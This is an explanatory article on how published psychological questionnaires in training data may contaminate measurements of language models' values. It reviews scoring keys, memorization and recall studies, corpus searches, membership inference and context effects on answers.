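# Memorized questionnaires and training-data contamination in measuring the values of language models

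## How questionnaires written for people end up in training data

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue any text it receives. Developers then adapt it to answer questions and carry out requests. To find out which values such a model expresses, researchers often give it a questionnaire that psychologists or sociologists wrote for people, and score its answers as they would score a person's. The method is cheap and lets researchers compare the results with decades of human data. But the questionnaires, their scoring rules and the results of earlier surveys are on the public web, where much of a model's training text comes from.

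Contamination here means that a model's training data contains a questionnaire, its scoring rules, its typical answers or its results, to an extent that could affect the measurement. People who raise the concern often treat three claims as one: that a model can reproduce or use this material, that it recognizes a questionnaire when the items appear in a prompt, and that its answers differ as a result. A researcher can establish the first claim in an afternoon but needs an experiment to establish the third.

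### Three instruments, scored by hand

The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory arranges ten basic values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. An item is a single question or statement in a questionnaire. Each PVQ item describes a person, and respondents rate how much that person is like them. One item begins "It is important to her to be rich" and then describes her wish for money and expensive things. The value, trait or moral concern that an item is meant to measure is called its construct, and this item's construct is power. A scoring key assigns items to constructs and turns answers into scores.

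GESIS, a German social science institute, publishes the 21-item version from the European Social Survey together with its scoring key. On this version, 1 means "very much like me" and 6 means "not like me at all". The scorer first subtracts each answer from 7 so that higher numbers mean greater importance. Suppose a respondent answers 5 to the portrait about being rich and 4 to the other power item, about getting respect and having people do what one says. These become 2 and 3, so her power score is their mean, 2.5. Her answers to the three items for universalism (concern for all people and for nature) are 1, 2 and 2, which become 6, 5 and 5, with a mean of 5.33. If her 21 reversed answers average 4.2, subtracting that average gives −1.7 for power and +1.13 for universalism. GESIS recommends this last step, called centering, for comparing people, because some respondents give high ratings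 to everything. Scoring all ten values this way produces her value profile.

The *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (MFQ; Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2008) divides moral concerns into five "foundations": harm and care, fairness, loyalty to the group, authority, and purity. Respondents rate statements such as "Compassion for those who are suffering is the most crucial virtue" from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The scorer adds up six answers for each foundation. For example, answers of 4, 5, 5, 3, 4 and 2 to the harm and care items give a score of 23 out of 30. The average for a politically moderate American is 20.2, according to the scoring sheet. Two further questions, one about being good at math, are included only to identify people who are not paying attention.

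The World Values Survey (WVS) is a survey of populations and has no key that turns one person's answers into a profile. Interviewers record a whole number for each question, most often from 1 to 10 (Libovický, 2026, *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*). In one long-running item, respondents rate the importance of God in their lives from 1 ("not at all important") to 10 ("very important"). Researchers who give such items to a model compare its answers with the averages or distributions for particular countries.

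On a reverse-scored item, agreement lowers the score for the construct. The PVQ and the MFQ have no such items. The subtraction from 7 above applies to the whole PVQ scale, and the instructions for *Two Short Measures of Values (TIVI and TwIVI)*, which belong to the same family of verbal portraits, explicitly rule out reverse scoring. Personality questionnaires do use it. In the ten-item Big Five Inventory, agreeing with "I see myself as someone who is reserved" lowers the extraversion score. Answers run from 1 to 5, and the scorer subtracts the answer to this item from 6. A respondent who answers 2 to "reserved" and 4 to the companion item about being outgoing therefore gets an extraversion score of 4, the average of 4 and 4. Without the reversal, she would get 3. With the reversal, a respondent who agrees strongly with both items also gets 3. Psychologists like such items because they keep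 a habit of agreeing from being mistaken for a trait, whereas on the MFQ that habit raises every score.

### From the web into a model

During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous collection of text. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, learned from about 300 billion tokens. Instruction tuning then trains the model to follow requests and answer as an assistant. The training cutoff is the date after which nothing entered the training data.

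Developers rarely disclose which pages they used, so a late training cutoff proves little about whether a model was trained on a particular page. A cutoff earlier than a questionnaire's publication can rule out training on it, but no current model has a cutoff early enough to rule out these three. The WVS began in 1981, the European Social Survey has carried its 21 portraits since 2002, and the 30-item MFQ dates from July 2008.

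Instruction tuning can shift a model's answers to value items whether or not the questionnaire was in its training data. In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023) asked Google's PaLM and several versions of GPT-3 each MFQ question 50 times and scored the most frequent answer with the published key. DaVinci3, a GPT-3 version they believed had been trained on human feedback, scored farther from the human groups than DaVinci2 did, and they suggest the extra training as a reason. So an unusual profile is not by itself a sign that a model memorized the questionnaire.

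### Four things a model may have learned

The wording of the items is the easiest part of a questionnaire to find. GESIS prints all 21 portraits on one page. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) offers the 40-item PVQ in 36 language versions and the revised 57-item one in 45, free for educational use. Teachers post the MFQ for their classes. But the wording doesn't include answers. On the GESIS page, each portrait appears next to the name of its value, so a model that merely continued the familiar text would produce "Power" rather than a number. Familiar wording could still affect the answer indirectly, if the model recognizes the prompt as a psychological test and draws on what it has learned about how people behave in tests.

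The scoring key is usually on the same page as the questionnaire or one click away. A model could use the key to aim its answers at a particular score. For many items it could do this without the key, because wanting to help the people around one obviously counts as kindness, for example. The ability to say what an item measures is called construct recognition, and it may come from memory or from reading the item. The key helps when what an item measures is less obvious. On the PVQ, being humble and modest counts toward tradition, but a respondent unfamiliar with the theory might well assign it to another value.

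Some documents also describe how people typically answer. The MFQ scoring sheet states that liberals score a bit higher on harm and fairness and much lower on the other three foundations, and that conservatives show the opposite pattern. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024) repeats the finding that Western cultures often put care and fairness first, while Eastern ones spread their emphasis more evenly. A model answering as a liberal American can follow these descriptions. Similar descriptions now exist for chatbots. Abdulhai and colleagues reported that the default answers of most of the models they tested resembled those of politically conservative people. Some papers print an item with a model's reply beside it. A later model could have learned from such pages what a chatbot is supposed to answer, but the pages alone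 don't show whether it would follow the pattern or correct for it.

Published survey results include average answers. GESIS lists a mean for each portrait from the 2012 round of the European Social Survey, which had 54,673 respondents in 29 countries. With the scale reversed, the portrait about being rich averages 3.10 overall and 2.70 in Germany, and the portrait about equal treatment averages 4.97 overall. *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2021), an open-access article, reports on 53,472 people. These figures could pull a model's answer toward the average of a population, or toward a single country's average when the prompt names the country. A model's rating of 3 for wealth may reflect mild indifference to money or the published 2012 average.

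### Why this differs from a leaked exam

Leaked exam questions raise scores because students who have seen the correct answers are more likely to give them. Machine-learning researchers worry about their benchmarks for the same reason. In *Machine Psychology*, Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) distinguish tests that measure performance from tests that characterize behavior, whose questions are "not designed with accuracy in mind". Value questionnaires are of the second kind. The portrait about being rich, for example, has no right answer, so contamination can't raise a model's accuracy on it.

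If a model with no knowledge of the MFQ would give the harm and care score of 23 from the worked example, knowledge of the moderate American average could lower that score toward 20. The remark about liberals could raise it if the model answers in a liberal voice. A model that took the items for a political test and kept to the middle of the scale would score near 15. The learned material might also agree with what the model would have answered anyway, leaving the score unchanged. All four outcomes are compatible with contamination, and the score alone is not enough to tell which has happened.

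A researcher who compares answers to old and new wordings therefore has to look for shifts in either direction, whereas with an exam it would be enough to look for a drop. The researcher also has to compare individual items, because totals can hide an effect. If three answers rise by a point and three fall by a point, the total does not change.

One kind of study comes closer to the exam case because it compares models' answers with a published human pattern. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) examined whether models rank values as people do and whether their answers show the correlations of Schwartz's circle. A model that had learned this pattern could look more human than it otherwise would, but the results do not settle how much this matters. With a plain prompt, the models did not resemble a human population. They came close when the prompt told them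 to answer as a person who holds a particular value. Stored knowledge of the human pattern therefore did not produce the pattern on its own, but an instruction to care about nature, for example, may lead a model to draw on a learned description of people who do.

### What knowledge of a questionnaire proves

Finding that a model can complete PVQ items from memory does not by itself invalidate its answers to them. A psychologist who has taught the PVQ for twenty years can recite its items and scoring key, but if she fills in the form honestly, her profile is as valid as anyone's. Her knowledge may make her self-conscious and would let her produce a false profile, but it does not show that she has produced one.

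The comparison with the psychologist shows that knowing a questionnaire doesn't by itself make the answers invalid, but it doesn't show that a model's answers are valid. Nobody doubts that the psychologist has values apart from the form, because her friends and colleagues have watched her act on them. Whether a model has such values is an open question, and the text from which it learned about values in general includes text about the questionnaire.

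One source of further evidence is to reword the items while keeping their meaning. If the answers shift, familiarity with the published text may be the cause. But models react to small changes in any prompt, so the shift has to be larger than the one the same rewording produces in items that no model could have memorized. The direction of the shift also matters. If answers to the published wording are closer to the published averages than answers to the new wording are, that would suggest the model learned the published results. A shift without this pattern looks more like ordinary instability.

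Researchers can also look at behavior outside the questionnaire. Abdulhai and colleagues did something similar with a charity task, in which GPT-3 donated 39 percent less under a prompt that made it put the harm foundation first than under one that favored loyalty. This shows that a prompt can change questionnaire scores and behavior together, though in a surprising direction, but it leaves open whether a model's default scores predict anything. If they don't, that would not prove contamination, because other problems could also separate a model's answers from its behavior. *The Personality Illusion* (2025), a paper on the gap between what models report about themselves and what they do, lists contamination as one of several concerns, along with the absence of lived experience and the reliability of the measures.

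### From a caveat to a measurement

Researchers have worried about questionnaires in training data for almost as long as they have given them to language models. In *Who is GPT-3?*, Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg (2022) gave GPT-3 a personality inventory and the 21 portraits, nearly in their original wording, with "they" in place of "he" or "she". They sampled up to 100 answers per item at each of eleven settings of temperature, which controls how random the output is. When each item came in a separate prompt, GPT-3 scored above the human average on all ten values, including both tradition and self-direction, which the researchers found hard to imagine in one person. When the prompt also contained the earlier items and answers, the scores formed a recognizable profile, with 5.42 for self-direction and 5.39 for universalism, against 2.17 for conformity and 2.74 for tradition.

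Some of the human figures in that comparison seem to be in the wrong columns. The mean printed for stimulation, 4.63, is exactly the average of the two self-direction items in GESIS's table. With the figures moved back, GPT-3 still scores higher than people on every value in the first condition, so the main contrast holds.

The profile may be more coherent because the model could see its earlier answers and keep to them, or because a longer stretch of the questionnaire made it easier to reproduce the structure that Schwartz's theory describes. Miotto and colleagues acknowledged that GPT-3 had plausibly seen both questionnaires in training and that their results might be artefacts of that exposure. They also suggested that the model might have learned from the scientific literature what profile researchers expect. They proposed using unpublished questionnaires or new, rephrased items, but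 noted that nobody has validated the new items, so nobody knows whether they measure the same thing.

Hagendorff and colleagues extended this caveat from one study to the field. In the August 2024 version of their article, they write that many studies take prompts from psychology without changing the wording or the order of tasks, so models may "simply reproduce known token patterns". They ask for new wordings, agents, orders and actions. This is feasible for a reasoning puzzle, because one can replace the characters and keep the logic. It is harder for a value item, because what the item measures depends mostly on its wording. For example, a portrait of someone who wants "a comfortable income" doesn't measure quite the same thing as a portrait of someone who wants to be rich.

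Until then, the argument was that models had probably learned the questionnaires because the material was on the web. In October 2025, Han, Song and colleagues presented what they call the first systematic evidence in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, which covers 21 models and four questionnaires, including the PVQ and the MFQ. They measured what the models had learned about the items and the scoring, but left the effect on ordinary answers to future work.

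## Testing whether a model already knows a questionnaire

The simplest way to find out whether a model knows a questionnaire is to ask it for the contents. Han and colleagues did this with five tasks in a study published in March 2026 in the Findings of EACL, a computational linguistics conference. Each model had to reproduce an item from its number, fill in a missing keyword, name the construct an item measures, give the score of each answer option, and choose the answer that produces a given score.

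They tested 21 models from six families, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025. The items came from the English versions of four questionnaires: the 40-item PVQ, the MFQ, the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI-44) and the Short Dark Triad (SD-3), which measures manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. They did not test the WVS. They ran every test three times at a temperature of 0.7, and the whole study cost about 50 dollars.

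### Recalling the wording

Han and colleagues tested item recall by giving a model the questionnaire's name and an item's number and asking for only the item's exact wording. They used another language model to filter out refusals, then scored the remaining replies by meaning, since a model may give the right content in other words. An embedding model converts each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine of the angle between two lists is close to 1 for texts that mean the same and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

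The average similarity between the replies and the real items is 0.31. As a baseline, Han and colleagues also compared each item with a short definition of its construct. For power, the definition is "Social status and prestige, control or dominance over people and resources". These definitions average 0.32, so a person who had never seen the items could do about as well as the average model by giving the matching definition each time.

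On the PVQ, the definitions score 0.41 and the models 0.37. (A plain average of the 21 figures printed for the PVQ is even lower, at 0.35.) The gap is wider on the MFQ, where the definitions score 0.30 and the models 0.17. The models score higher only on the two personality questionnaires, by 0.04 on the BFI-44 and 0.05 on the SD-3. Han and colleagues write that a score near the baseline suggests a reply no more specific than a generic definition. Yet in their conclusion they describe current models as "accurately recalling questionnaire items", which their baseline doesn't support for the average model.

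The results support memorization for GPT-5, at least in part. Its replies have an average similarity of 0.56 to the original items, with 0.70 on the SD-3, 0.67 on the BFI-44 and 0.54 on the PVQ, but its 0.31 on the MFQ only matches the definitions' score. The model that filtered out refusals also rated each reply's similarity to the original from 1 (highly dissimilar) to 6 (highly similar). GPT-5 averages 5.74 on the BFI-44, so it apparently knows nearly every item on that questionnaire by number. On the PVQ it averages 2.77, which is on the dissimilar side of the scale, and no other model averages above 2.0. Ten of the 21 models beat the definitions' 0.41 on the PVQ, most by a few hundredths, but all the portraits share a format, so any reply in that format will resemble them to some degree.

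Refusals make some of these figures unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the highest similarity in the study, 0.95 on the MFQ, but it refused 96.9 percent of those requests, which leaves only three replies across 32 items and three runs. GPT-5's 0.70 on the SD-3 comes from the 31 percent of requests it answered. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B refused at least 88 percent of requests on every questionnaire. A model may refuse because it doesn't know the item or because its developer trained it not to reproduce published text, and the refusal rate doesn't show which.

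The recall test can also underestimate how much a model has memorized, because it depends on the numbering, and the PVQ exists in several versions. A model that recited all 40 portraits in the wrong order would score poorly, even though it had memorized them. A better scoring method would compare each reply with every item in the questionnaire and find the closest match. This would give credit for a real item under the wrong number, but not for a reply that only imitates the style.

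The keyword test avoids the numbering problem. The model has to fill in the most informative word of an item, which has been masked. The prompt describes the text as an item from a psychological questionnaire but does not name the questionnaire. A psychology expert chose the keywords, and three other annotators mostly agreed. The models supplied the exact word for 39 percent of the items on average, and GPT-5 for 79 percent.

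This test has no chance level, because how easily one can guess a word depends on the rest of the sentence. The PVQ portrait about being rich also mentions money and expensive things, so a reader who has never seen the questionnaire would probably fill in "rich". But "I see myself as someone who is" could continue with hundreds of adjectives. More than one item in the BFI-44 has this form, so even a person who knew the inventory by heart could not be sure which adjective to supply. GPT-5 still found 84 percent of the BFI-44 keywords, which is stronger evidence of memory than its 88 percent on the PVQ.

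Instead of a chance level, Han and colleagues use the tenth percentile of the 21 models' success rates as a baseline, assuming that the weakest models are the least contaminated. This baseline is 0.16 for the BFI-44, 0.18 for the SD-3, 0.25 for the MFQ and 0.41 for the PVQ. They call the choice heuristic and warn that even low-scoring models may be contaminated. The PVQ baseline could mean that nearly every model has learned the portraits, or that a model can guess about two in five keywords without having seen the questionnaire. Han and colleagues also suggest that a model scoring 0.5 knows the keyword for about half the items, but this is true only if none of its correct answers are guesses.

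### Applying the scoring key

To test construct recognition, Han and colleagues gave the model the name of the questionnaire, the full list of constructs and one item, and asked which construct the item measures. They scored the replies with F1, which combines precision and recall for each construct. Suppose a questionnaire has three power items, and a model assigns four items to power, including those three. Its precision is 3/4, because three of its four choices are right, and its recall is 3/3, because it found all three power items. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, here 1.5/1.75, or 0.86. The final score is the average F1 over all constructs.

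Random guessing gives an F1 of about one divided by the number of constructs, or 0.1 for the PVQ's ten values and 0.2 for the five constructs in each of the BFI-44 and the MFQ. The models average 0.94, and GPT-5 gets 1.00. Han and colleagues conclude that models already know which construct each item measures.

The prompt for option scores contains an item, its construct and the answer options, and asks for the number of points that each option adds to the construct. It tells the model to reverse the scores if the item requires it. Han and colleagues measured the mean absolute error:

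MAE = (1 / (N × R)) × Σ |correct score − model's score|

Here N is the number of items, R is the number of answer options per item, and the sum runs over every option of every item. For example, the ten-item Big Five Inventory has two extraversion items. The options for the item about being outgoing, from "disagree strongly" to "agree strongly", are worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points. The same options for the item about being reserved are worth 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. A model that does not reverse the scores for the reserved item answers 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 both times. Its errors are 0 for every option of the outgoing item and 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4 for the reserved one. They add up to 12, and dividing by the ten options gives an error of 1.2.

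A model that picks each score at random from 1 to 5 would be off by 1.6 points on average. There are 25 equally likely pairs of correct score and guess. Five pairs differ by 0, eight by 1, six by 2, four by 3 and two by 4, which gives an average difference of 40/25, or 1.6. On a six-point scale, the average is 1.94. The models' actual average error is 0.44, and GPT-5's is 0.01.

In the target-score test, the model receives an item, its construct, the answer options and a score, and must choose the option that produces that score. For example, to score 5 on extraversion with the item about being reserved, it must choose "disagree strongly". The targets are the lowest, middle and highest scores, and the measure is again the mean absolute error. On a five-point scale, a random choice is off by an average of 2 points for the lowest or highest target and 1.2 for the middle one. The overall average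 is 1.73, compared with 2.17 on a six-point scale. The models' average error is 0.45, and GPT-5's is 0.10.

| Test | Measure | Comparison level | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce an item from its number | Similarity (higher means more knowledge) | 0.32, definition of the construct | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Fill in the masked keyword | Share correct (higher) | 0.16 to 0.41, tenth percentile of models | 0.39 | 0.79 |
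| Name the construct | F1 (higher) | 0.1 to 0.33, chance | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Score the answer options | Mean error (lower) | 1.60 or 1.94, chance | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| Hit a target score | Mean error (lower) | 1.73 or 2.17, chance | 0.45 | 0.10 |

### How much of this is memory

Han and colleagues take the five results together as evidence that most models are contaminated with these questionnaires. But only item recall clearly requires memory, and on that test the average model does no better than a definition. A model could pass the construct recognition and scoring tests by reading the item in the prompt, especially when the prompt also lists the possible constructs.

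The option-score test is even easier on the two value questionnaires, the PVQ and the MFQ. Neither has reverse-scored items, so the model only has to number the options from least to most agreement. Only the personality questionnaires require it to notice when agreement lowers a score. Even then, the prompt names the construct and mentions reversal, and anyone who knows what extraversion means can work out that reserved people have less of it.

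To measure how well a model can do by reading alone, researchers could run the same tests on items that no model could have seen, such as items written from scratch after the training cutoff. If a model named the constructs of familiar and new items equally well, its score on the familiar ones would be no evidence of memorization. If it did much better on the familiar ones, the difference would estimate the effect of memorization, provided that the new items were equally clear. Han and colleagues used no such items, and their chance levels assume blind guessing, which is a very weak baseline for a language model.

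Their figures contain some evidence for reading skill. GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of GPT-5, is below average at recalling items (0.28) and supplying keywords (0.34), yet it hits target scores as well as GPT-5 does, with an error of 0.10, so it isn't relying on a good memory for the items. GPT-4o, by contrast, gives nearly perfect option scores, with an error of 0.10, but misses the targets by 0.77 on average. If both tests measured a stored scoring key, GPT-4o should have done well on both.

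Llama 3.1 405B is the oddest case, with an average error of 2.29 on option scores and worse-than-chance results on every questionnaire. A model that simply didn't know the key would score near chance, so an error this large suggests a systematic mistake, such as listing the scores in reverse order. On a five-point scale, a complete reversal gives an error of 2.4, and the model's error on the BFI-44 is 2.25. Yet it hits target scores far better than chance, with an error of 0.60, so it can evidently tell which end of the scale is which. Its poor option scores probably result from how it interpreted the prompt. Without the two Llama models, which have the largest errors, the average error on this test falls from 0.44 to 0.29.

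Some results do suggest that models remember more than the visible meaning of the items. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reaches an F1 of 1.00 on the PVQ and GPT-5 reaches 0.99, so they misplaced almost no items and must have assigned the portrait about being humble and modest to tradition. This suggests that they know Schwartz's theory, which they could have learned from a textbook as easily as from the questionnaire. Items like this one, where the scoring key departs from the obvious reading, would best test whether a model has learned the key. Han and colleagues report only one F1 per questionnaire, so we don't know how the other models handled such items.

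Han and colleagues find stronger contamination for the BFI-44 and the PVQ than for the MFQ and the SD-3, and suggest greater exposure online as the reason, but this comparison is less clear than it looks.

| Questionnaire | Similarity of recalled items | Similarity of definitions | Keywords | F1 for constructs | Error, option scores | Error, target scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFI-44 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
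| PVQ-40 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| MFQ | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| SD-3 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.41 |

In support, the paper gives citation counts for one publication per questionnaire: 12,560 for the Big Five Inventory, 7,087 for the PVQ, 4,226 for the MFQ and 3,369 for the SD-3. However, the Big Five publication introduced the ten-item version, and the ranking by citations doesn't match the ranking by results very well. The SD-3 has the fewest citations but does better than the MFQ on recalled items and on both kinds of scoring error. The PVQ has by far the highest keyword score, perhaps because its items have explanatory second sentences. It also has the lowest F1, probably because its ten values, each similar to some of the others, are harder to tell apart than three or five constructs.

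The MFQ's large scoring errors may even come from knowledge of the questionnaire. Its scale starts at 0, but the option-score prompt said that all scores are positive integers, so a model that had memorized the real scale had to depart from it to follow the prompt. The target-score results fit this explanation: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GLM-4.5 and Qwen3 235B make almost no errors on the other three questionnaires (at most 0.03) but miss by 0.39 to 0.53 on the MFQ. This looks like confusion over whether the scale starts at 0 or 1.

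Han and colleagues also suggest that contamination grows with model size. Within the GPT-5 family, item recall and keyword completion improve from the smallest model to the largest. But the largest Qwen3 model does worse than the smallest on keywords (0.18 against 0.29), constructs (0.78 against 0.94) and option scores (1.06 against 0.21, where lower is better), and Llama 3.1 405B does worse than the 70B version on constructs and option scores. Larger models also tend to read and follow instructions better, so the GPT-5 trend could come from either contamination or these general abilities.

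The models never answered an item for themselves in any of the five tests, so the tests don't show what effect memorization has on ordinary answers. They also don't measure whether models recognize a questionnaire without help, since the prompts either named it or said that the text came from one. The paper's only evidence on unprompted recognition is one illustration, in which GPT-4o identifies an item as part of the Big Five Inventory and connects it with extraversion.

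### A recall test on models from 2026

The models in that study are all from 2025 or earlier. The only published recall test on models released in 2026 appears to be part of *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, August 2026), an audit of whether models can stand in for survey respondents. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave 37 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the demographic profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had them answer as those people. The questionnaires, all in Lithuanian translation, measured work performance, work engagement and attitudes toward change at work rather than values.

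A model could have produced realistic answers because it had seen these translations in training. To check this, the researchers asked for the items in two ways. One prompt gave the questionnaire's name and an item's number, as Han and colleagues' prompt did. The other showed the preceding item word for word and asked for the next one. The second prompt helps a model that has stored the questionnaire as continuous text but can't retrieve an item by number alone.

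The researchers scored replies by edit distance, the smallest number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. They divided this by the length of the text, so identical texts score 0 and texts with nothing in common score 1. One item reads "I don't like changes" in English, which is 20 characters long. The reply "I don't like change" lacks one character, so its distance is 0.05. They counted a distance of 0.30 or less as substantially verbatim recall.

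Unlike the embedding similarity in the earlier study, edit distance measures wording rather than meaning. "I like changes" differs from the example by six characters, so it would just pass at 0.30 even though it means the opposite. "Change is something I dislike" keeps the meaning but would fail by a wide margin. The method therefore detects memorized wording well but misses a model that remembers only the content.

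Verbatim recall was rare. Qwen 3.5 397B had the highest rate, 4.7 percent, or about three items in 64. Five other models reached 3.1 percent, and 22 of the 37 reproduced none. The recall rate was almost unrelated to how closely a model's survey answers resembled the human data (rank correlation −0.04). This correlation is not very informative, however, because more than half the models are tied at zero and the rest differ by a few items at most.

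When they couldn't recall an item, the GPT-5.4 and Claude models mostly replied that they didn't know. Several Gemini and open-weight models instead invented a single Lithuanian sentence about the right construct, which a reader could easily mistake for part of the questionnaire. The distance between the invented items and the real ones was typically 0.7 to 0.9. The paper refers to transcripts of such replies in an appendix, but the appendix discusses a different example, so readers can't judge the invented items.

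The invented items help explain the average of 0.31 in the 21-model study. A model that has learned a questionnaire's topic but not its items can still write a sentence on that topic in the right style. An embedding model will rate this sentence as somewhat similar to the real item, much as it does a definition. A recall test based on similarity of meaning therefore needs a baseline score for plausible invented items. Testing for exact wording largely avoids this problem.

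Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė conclude that verbatim memorization did not drive their results. This seems right for the Lithuanian wording, although a model may have learned from a text that it can't recite. They acknowledge that models could still have drawn on the English originals. For example, when asked for a Lithuanian item, GLM-5.1 produced a long passage of English reasoning that gave the correct number of items in the work performance questionnaire and wording consistent with the English version. A model that remembered an English item and translated it would often choose different words from the official translator, so the edit-distance test would not detect the memorization.

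The low rates also can't be assumed to hold for the PVQ or the MFQ in English. The Lithuanian translations are available mainly through a 2020 master's thesis and the original publications, whereas English value items appear on many pages. There seems to be no comparable test of the PVQ, the MFQ or the WVS on models of 2026, so it is unknown how much of these questionnaires current models can recite. Given GPT-5's results on the BFI-44, some of them can probably recite a good deal.

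### Searching the training data

Asking a model what it knows doesn't establish where it learned it. For a few models, researchers can examine the training data directly. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) released Dolma, an English corpus of three trillion tokens from web pages, scientific papers, code, public-domain books, social media posts and encyclopedic texts, along with the tools they used to build it. They released it partly because even open models often come without their training data.

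A search of the training data would start by counting the documents that contain the exact text of each item. It should include the "he" and "she" versions and allow for differences in punctuation and line breaks. The matching pages are at least as informative as the count, because they show whether the items appeared next to their scoring key or national averages. A recall test cannot reveal this, because a model's ability to recite an item does not show what else was on the page.

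If an item appears in a corpus, a model trained on that corpus could have learned it, but may not have. A 1,500-token copy of a questionnaire makes up one part in two billion of Dolma. One copy may be too little for a model to learn from, but hundreds would probably be enough. A researcher could test this by combining the search with a recall test on a model trained on the same corpus. If the model recited items with many copies better than items with few, that would link its knowledge to the text, which neither method can do alone.

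A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because exact matching misses translations, paraphrases and text garbled in extraction from a PDF. The model may also have seen the questionnaire during instruction tuning, which uses other data. The result applies only to models trained on the corpus searched, so it does not cover GPT-5 and the other commercial models that most value studies examine. Still, a search takes little effort and requires no assumptions about how models store text. No one appears to have published such a search for the items of a value questionnaire.

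### Inferring exposure from probabilities

When the training data are secret, researchers can use membership inference to try to determine from a model's behavior whether a text was among them. Most methods use the probability that the model assigns to each token of a text given the tokens before it. As the survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (2025) explains, models predict texts from their training data better than other texts. The simplest method computes perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the whole text, and classifies the text as training data if its perplexity is low enough.

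Low perplexity can have other causes, however. Most words of a PVQ portrait are common and predictable, so a model will find the text unsurprising whether or not it has seen it. A method called Min-K% therefore looks only at the tokens that the model found least likely. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) gives the formula:

Min-K%(x) = (1 / E) × Σ log p(token | preceding tokens)

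The sum covers the K percent of tokens with the lowest probabilities, and E is the number of those tokens. Suppose an item has 20 tokens and K is 10, so the score uses two tokens. A model that was not trained on the item might give them probabilities of 0.001 and 0.01. The natural logarithms are −6.9 and −4.6, and their average, −5.8, is the score. A model that has learned the item might give the same tokens 0.2 and 0.5, for a score of −1.2. The researcher classifies every text that scores above a chosen threshold as part of the training data. A refined version, Min-K%++, first adjusts each token's log probability for how predictable the next token was at that point in the text.

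In practice the difference is often much smaller than in this example. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025) reports a test of these methods on Llemr, a model for clinical records. The measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen text from outside the training data. Random guessing would give 0.5. Min-K% reached about 0.51, and the best setting of Min-K%++ reached 0.55. With a threshold strict enough to misclassify only 1 percent of the outside texts, Min-K% detected about 1 percent of the training texts. The methods may perform differently on a questionnaire, but these results show that a researcher can't rely on a score without first checking the method on texts known to be in or outside the training data.

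A single questionnaire item is short, so a score based on its few tokens will be noisy. But a questionnaire contains dozens of items that probably entered the training data together, so a researcher can pool their scores. The comparison texts matter more than the formula. They should be items written after the training cutoff, in the same style and on the same constructs. News articles or encyclopedia entries would differ from a value portrait in so many ways that a difference in probability would mean little.

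These methods also need the probabilities of the tokens in the prompt, which many commercial services don't provide. For models on those services, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* includes a multiple-choice method that treats high accuracy at identifying the original text as a sign that the model was trained on it. For the PVQ, the prompt would show the published portrait among three paraphrases and ask which is the original. Guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. Unlike the recall test, this would detect a model that recognizes the wording but can't produce it from an item's number. It would still need a control, since a model might choose the published version because it sounds more natural. Repeating the test with new items and their paraphrases would reveal this bias.

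A researcher with access to token probabilities can also test whether a model has learned the order of the items, by comparing the probability of the whole questionnaire in its published order with its probability in many shuffled orders. The style and content of the items are the same in every version, and the published order is largely arbitrary. If that order is still more probable than nearly all the others, the model has very likely learned it. As with corpus searches, no published study seems to have applied any of these membership tests to a value questionnaire.

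## Testing whether recognizing a questionnaire changes the answers

A model may remember a questionnaire without its answers depending on recognizing it. To test for this dependence, researchers keep the items the same and vary how easily the model can tell that it is taking a test. They can give each item in a separate conversation, put several in one prompt, or give a single item and name the test it comes from. Grouping items makes the test easier to recognize, because one question about being reserved could come up in many conversations, but twenty such questions in a row are almost certainly a personality test.

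If the answers stay the same in all these conditions, recognition probably has little effect on them. If they change, something in the surrounding context must be the cause, since the item itself is identical, but it is harder to show that the cause is recognition.

### One personality item or twenty

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024). Its models are long out of date, so its figures are mainly of historical interest, but later studies still rely on its controls.

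The researchers used a public 100-item inventory of the Big Five personality traits, with answers from 1 to 5. They gave the items in batches of 1 to 20 and started a new session for each batch, so that a model never saw the earlier ones. They ran each condition 30 times. GPT-4's average scores changed as follows:

| Trait | One item per prompt | Twenty items per prompt | Change in human standard deviations |
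|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | 1.11 |

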